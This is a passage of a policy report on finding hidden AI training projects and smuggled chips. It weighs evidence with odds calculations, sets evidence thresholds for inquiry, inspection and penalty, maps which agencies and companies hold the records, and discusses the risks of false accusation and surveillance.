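| Power signal as well | about 32 | about 12 | 73% |

The same calculation in odds is 1/399 × 1.1 × 10 × 96 ≈ 2.65, or a probability of about 73 percent. The first two clues leave the probability below 3 percent, and the power signal raises it the rest of the way. But the result is easy to distort.

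| Change to the example | New result |
|---|---|
| Investigator counts a nominee director as a further tenfold clue | 96% |
| One in ten ordinary sites is training a model for an ordinary reason | 20% |
| Meter detects 60% of training and gives 5% false alarms | 25% |
| One site in 4,000 hides a developer | 21% |

Investigators can become too confident by counting the same clue twice. Suppose they cannot verify the end user because its only director is a nominee. The nominee and the failed check are then one clue, and multiplying the odds by ten for each wrongly turns a reasonable suspicion into near certainty. The same problem arises when five newspapers repeat one leaked document, or when a meter gives a second alarm because the same innocent program is still running. Before multiplying again, an investigator should ask whether the second clue would still be likely to appear if the first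 had an innocent explanation.

The 20 percent result reflects the fact that the meter detects training of any kind but does not identify who is behind it. A tenant may be training a model below the legal threshold or for an openly named customer, or may never have told the building's operator about the training. The 73 percent figure assumes that ordinary sites do not train models, which is plausible if they all serve finished models but much less so if they include universities and start-ups. Undeclared training may break a rule, but it does not by itself prove that the tenant has a hidden owner.

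The 25 percent result shows what could happen if the simulated rates do not hold in a real building with old equipment, several tenants and an operator who may know about the meter. A trial at sites where investigators already know what the chips are doing would replace the least certain number in the calculation. The 1-in-400 starting figure is harder to improve, because nobody knows how many hidden projects exist. An investigator should therefore report a range, and 20 to 75 percent would be fair here.

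### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

How likely a company's guilt must be to justify action depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Action is worthwhile when the chance of guilt exceeds H ÷ (H + B), where H is the harm of acting against an innocent company and B is the good of acting against a guilty one. The ratios below are again invented.

| Action | Assumed harm and benefit | Minimum chance of guilt | In the example |
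|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry: a private request for leases, accounts and customer names | Benefit 49 times the harm | 2% | Justified after the failed end-user check |
| Inspection: a visit and a search of the machines' records | Equal | 50% | Justified at 73%, doubtful at 25% |
| Penalty: a fine or a public accusation | Harm 19 times the benefit | 95% | Not justified without direct evidence |

In practice, the inquiry would have to come before the power signal, because the meter must be installed inside the site. An operator's refusal to install it should count only slightly against the tenant, because honest operators may also refuse, to protect their customers.

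To impose a penalty, an official has to show that a particular company broke a particular rule. A calculation about typical sites cannot show that, however high the result. The evidence should include something specific to the company, such as a loan agreement that gives Juniper control of Hazel or an engineer's testimony that matches the training records. The company should also have a chance to reply.

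American export rules allow some severe measures on less evidence. BIS can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy interests. This lower standard makes sense for pausing a shipment, because BIS can release the chips later, but it is harder to defend for a public listing, which can ruin a company before anyone has tested the evidence.

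### Who holds the evidence?

No single office has all the records that the example needs.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What limits sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and serial numbers | Nvidia, server makers, resellers | Commercial secrecy |
| Licence applications and end-user checks | BIS | Confidentiality under export-control law |
| Tenants and chip-hours | Cloud providers | Customer contracts, privacy and competition law |
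| Payments | Banks and FinCEN | Bank secrecy and strict limits on disclosing suspicious activity reports |
| Power readings | Site operators and utilities | Trade secrets and site security |
| Intercepted messages and informants | Intelligence agencies | Danger to sources and methods |

American banks can share some suspicions with one another under legal protection. Elm can't take part because it is a cloud company, and Hazel's bank could not tell Elm that it had filed a report. Elm and the bank might each hold part of the evidence against Hazel for years without combining it.

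The Megaspeed affair shows why investigators need a record of who told whom what, and when. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company did not know there was a problem. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what Nvidia was told. Nvidia has more to explain if the department warned it early. Otherwise, the government was holding back information that could have stopped sales.

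Congress can sometimes overcome this secrecy. The figures on chip licences for China became public because Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export-control law. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in that law's history. But publishing the figures after the licences have been approved is a poor substitute for letting the right officials compare records beforehand.

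The reward bill would let BIS share what an informant tells it with other federal agencies and foreign police, subject to confidentiality rules. This would help investigators trace a company through several countries. It might also deter an engineer from reporting if the police in their country are close to the developer, so BIS should remove details that could identify the informant before it sends anything abroad.

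A small office with legal access to each kind of record would be the most practical arrangement. It could ask a bank or cloud provider about one named company without collecting everyone's data, and it would need a written reason for each request. Because it would check only named companies, it would still miss those that nobody had thought to ask about.

### False accusation, surveillance and escalation

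In the example, 12 of the 44 sites that pass all three tests are innocent. A quiet inspection would disrupt them for a few days, but if officials name them, lenders and suppliers may leave before anyone finds the mistake. Mast's announcement described some companies in Nvidia's applications as "possible chip-smuggling fronts", and the word "possible" does little to protect such a company once the phrase is in a press release.

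Rewards could add to the problem by encouraging exaggerated reports. The Senate's bill sensibly requires anyone who wants an award to submit the information under penalty of perjury, and lets BIS ban people who repeatedly send in reports without substance. The bill does less to address BIS's own incentives. IAPS warned that BIS might pursue unjust penalties if it could spend the proceeds on enforcement generally, and the bill still allows that spending once BIS has paid the informants.

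The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. Finding one hidden developer could mean examining the payments, customers and private messages of many people who have done nothing wrong, and a government could keep using the system to watch dissidents or commercial rivals. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to projects that use thousands of chips and restrict interviews to a narrow list of agreed questions. They also advise against developing better lie detectors because they could be abused. The chip threshold protects most people but lets a developer hide in many small clusters. This trade-off is reasonable while frontier training still needs so much hardware.

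A false accusation between states could be dangerous. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after confidently claiming that it had banned weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. A government that accuses another of hiding an AI project may have difficulty showing its evidence, because doing so could expose an informant. The accused state may treat the spying as hostile, or speed up its own work in case the accuser is preparing to act.

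Doing without verification carries a similar risk, since each state may assume the other is cheating. Baker and colleagues argue that rivals will accept limits on AI only if they can check each other's compliance. They also suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors already can. The accuser could then ask for access without revealing its source, but only if both states had agreed to inspections beforehand.
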